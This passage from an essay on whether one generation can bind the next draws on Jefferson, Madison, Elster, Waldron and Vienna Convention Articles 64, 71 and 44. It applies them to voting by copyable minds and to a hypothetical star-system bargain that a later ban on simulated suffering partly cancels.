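2. A generation has no more rights than the individuals in it, so it cannot bind the next generation either.
3. According to French mortality tables, half the adults alive at any time will be dead in about nineteen years. By then the majority that made a law no longer exists.
4. Every law and constitution therefore expires after nineteen years. Enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

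Jefferson argued that the power of the living to repeal laws they dislike is not enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation often prevent repeal even when most people want it.

Madison raised practical objections to regular expiry in his reply of February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He warned that it would create new factions, might leave the country without a government, and would cause most property rights to lapse at the same time. He also argued that the dead can sometimes bind the living, because people inherit improvements as well as debts, and a debt taken on to resist a conquest may benefit the unborn. He preferred to assume that people consent to an existing law if they do not object to it.

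Madison had the better argument about prohibitions, because even a short gap in a ban on slavery could be disastrous for the people enslaved during it. But Jefferson's point about repeal is also strong, and tacit consent means little when people have no chance to object. Jefferson himself enslaved hundreds of people, and neither he nor Madison counted enslaved people as part of the majority.

A scheduled review could meet both concerns if every prohibition stayed in force unless the review changed it. This combination is an inference, and neither man proposed it. Nineteen years is a fairly realistic interval. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of constitutions last longer than that.

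### Binding yourself and binding others

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to explain precommitment, in which people limit their own later choices because they expect to choose badly. Many lawyers have defended entrenched rights as a form of precommitment. But in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster conceded that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, as Rutledge was when he demanded protection against the northern states.

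The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron goes further in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), arguing that Ulysses knows the song will disturb his judgment, whereas citizens who change their minds about rights may have found better reasons. An entrenched clause gives an earlier majority's view more weight than theirs, which Waldron considers disrespectful to people who are equally capable of judging.

This is a strong objection to putting disputed questions beyond the reach of voters. It is weaker when the change would let a majority enslave, kill or silence some voters, because those people could not take part equally in the next decision. Waldron's concern for an equal say therefore supports keeping the floor to a short list of protections and making the most basic ones especially hard to weaken.

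### Who counts as everyone?

The International Law Commission's test for a peremptory norm gives every state equal weight, and governments have already tried to add states under their control. In 1945 the Soviet Union obtained separate UN seats for Ukraine and Byelorussia, which gave Moscow three votes. South Africa declared four homelands independent between 1976 and 1981. If other countries had admitted them to the UN, South Africa might have controlled five votes.

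Copyable minds would make this problem far worse. Forethought's imaginary Stalin, who fills his government with copies of himself, could fill the electorate in the same way. If every mind had one vote, whoever owned the most computers could decide what the floor prohibited. There are several possible remedies, all of them inferences here:

- People could fix the list of voters when they first agree on the floor. But the UN had only 51 founding members, and just four were African: Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa. A fixed list would have excluded most of the states that pressed for a ban on apartheid.
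- Copies could share one vote until their views differed enough to count separately. This would stop a ruler from multiplying votes, but it could also leave a million exploited copies with almost no say.
- A change could require a majority in each of several groups as well as overall.

Some constitutions already use group majorities. Since 2001, changes to Macedonia's constitutional articles on local self-government have needed the votes of two-thirds of the members of parliament, including a majority of those from minority communities. The American Constitution gives each state a veto over the loss of its equal vote in the Senate. The Heritage Foundation explains that this protection is permanent, though a state can waive it. It contrasts this with the Constitution's protection for the slave trade, which was absolute but temporary.

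A "representative" majority could then mean one that includes groups that formed their values separately, so a million copies of one mind would count as a single group. Somebody would have to define the groups, though, and a faction could gain votes by splitting itself into several. Lowering a protection could also require the consent of the people it protects.

People who do not exist yet cannot vote, but a trustee could represent them. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, though the commissioner mainly advises public bodies and cannot veto laws. A trustee can reasonably say that future people would not want to be enslaved or tortured. It is much harder to say what they would think about drugs, religion or family life, and whoever appoints the trustee will influence the answer. This is another reason to make basic protections harder to lower than to extend.

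### Adapting Article 64

A rule like Article 64, which ends treaties that conflict with a new peremptory norm, could also cover bargains over the future. States did not write the Vienna Convention for this purpose, so the whole adaptation is an inference, but the first three rules closely follow its text:

1. A new prohibition ends any permission for the conduct from the date the prohibition takes effect (Article 64).
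2. Completed exchanges stand, but nobody may maintain a situation that itself breaches the prohibition (Article 71).
3. The harmless clauses survive if they are separable, were not essential to the other party's consent, and would not be unjust to continue (Article 44).
4. Boundaries, promises of peace and protections for third parties survive even if the other clauses fall. This rule is new, although Article 60(5) does something similar for humanitarian protections when one party breaches a treaty.
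5. A public register records the date of each new prohibition. This is also new, and it would remove the uncertainty about when a peremptory norm emerged.

Suppose two groups, the Gardeners and the Historians, have equal claims to 100 star systems. The Gardeners want wilderness. The Historians want to study old wars by running simulations whose inhabitants are conscious and suffer. The Historians give the Gardeners ten of their fifty systems, and in return the Gardeners promise to supply them with simulation machines for 1,000 years. Each group may do as it likes in its own systems, and both promise never to attack the other.

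Two hundred years later, a very large and representative majority adds a ban on making conscious minds suffer for research.

| Part of the bargain | After the ban |
|---|---|
| Permission to run the simulations | Ends |
| Simulations already running | The suffering must stop at once |
| Future deliveries of simulation machines | End |
| Research and income from earlier simulations | The Historians keep them |
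| The division of the star systems | Stands, apart from a possible refund |
| The promise not to attack | Survives |

The Historians cannot comply by switching off the machines if that would kill the inhabitants. They have to end the simulated wars and let the inhabitants live, just as a slave owner has to free people and not merely stop making them work. They may keep their research because this causes no further suffering. Like the woman in the Saramaka example, the inhabitants would have no remedy under a rule modelled on Article 71 for what they suffered before the ban.

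The refund is harder to settle. The Historians gave up ten systems for 1,000 years of deliveries and received only 200 years' worth, so the Gardeners have earned two of the ten. Under Article 71, the Gardeners could argue that the transfer was complete and keep all ten. It would be fairer to make them return eight, or supply ordinary machines of equal value for the remaining 800 years. This would repay the Historians for the machines they never received, but not for the loss of their simulations.

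Without the fourth rule, a ban intended to prevent suffering could also release both groups from their promise not to fight. The Historians would not have agreed to the bargain without permission for their simulations, so that permission was an essential part of it. If the Gardeners relied on the ban to stop their deliveries, the Historians would be "the other party" under Article 44, and the whole bargain would fall.

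### Would anyone still make the bargain?

The Historians might refuse a bargain that later generations can partly cancel, but a modest refund can make agreement much easier. As an invented example, suppose the bargain is worth 100 units to them if the ban never comes and 20 if it does, while having no bargain is worth 50. They should agree only if they think the chance of a ban is below 62.5 percent. If a refund raises the value of a cancelled bargain from 20 units to 40, they can accept a chance of up to about 83 percent.

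Some deterrence is useful, because it falls most heavily on groups whose plans many people already consider wrong. Jefferson welcomed a similar effect, since he thought that limiting public debts to nineteen years would make lenders more cautious and wars harder to finance. Madison worried about the effect on everyone else, because he expected property to lose value as the expiry date approached, people to work less steadily, and shrewd people to profit at others' expense. A minority with an unusual but harmless way of life would face similar uncertainty about what the majority might ban.

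We can learn little from the Vienna Convention about how large this effect would be. Article 64 has not visibly discouraged governments from making treaties, but it has hardly ever applied.

A notice period would give the parties time to adjust. The American clause of 1787 in effect gave slave traders twenty years' notice, and they used the last few years to bring in as many people as they could. Notice is reasonable for closing factories or ending supply contracts, but the people a practice harms should not have to wait for it to end.

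Compensation would also make agreement easier, but it can reward the wrong people, as when Britain paid slave owners and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. When Jefferson discussed abolishing feudal privileges, he called repayment a matter of generosity and not of right, because the holders had bought something nobody had a right to sell. If compensation were generous, a group could also adopt a cruel practice in order to be paid for giving it up. Refunding only what the other side has not yet earned, as in the example, avoids most of this.

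Limiting irreversible acts until the first review seems more valuable than notice or compensation. Groups could hold star systems on long leases, much like Jefferson's usufruct, and keep them open to inspection. They could also agree not to build defences that nobody could overcome. These proposals are inferences too, meant for the case where star systems are easier to defend than to attack.

Waiting would lose little by cosmic standards. Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that a year's delay loses about one five-billionth of the universe humanity could reach, so a thousand years would lose about one part in five million. Enforcing the leases is the greater risk, because an authority strong enough to enter every star system could also take them all. The limit on irreversible acts would therefore have to bind that authority as well.
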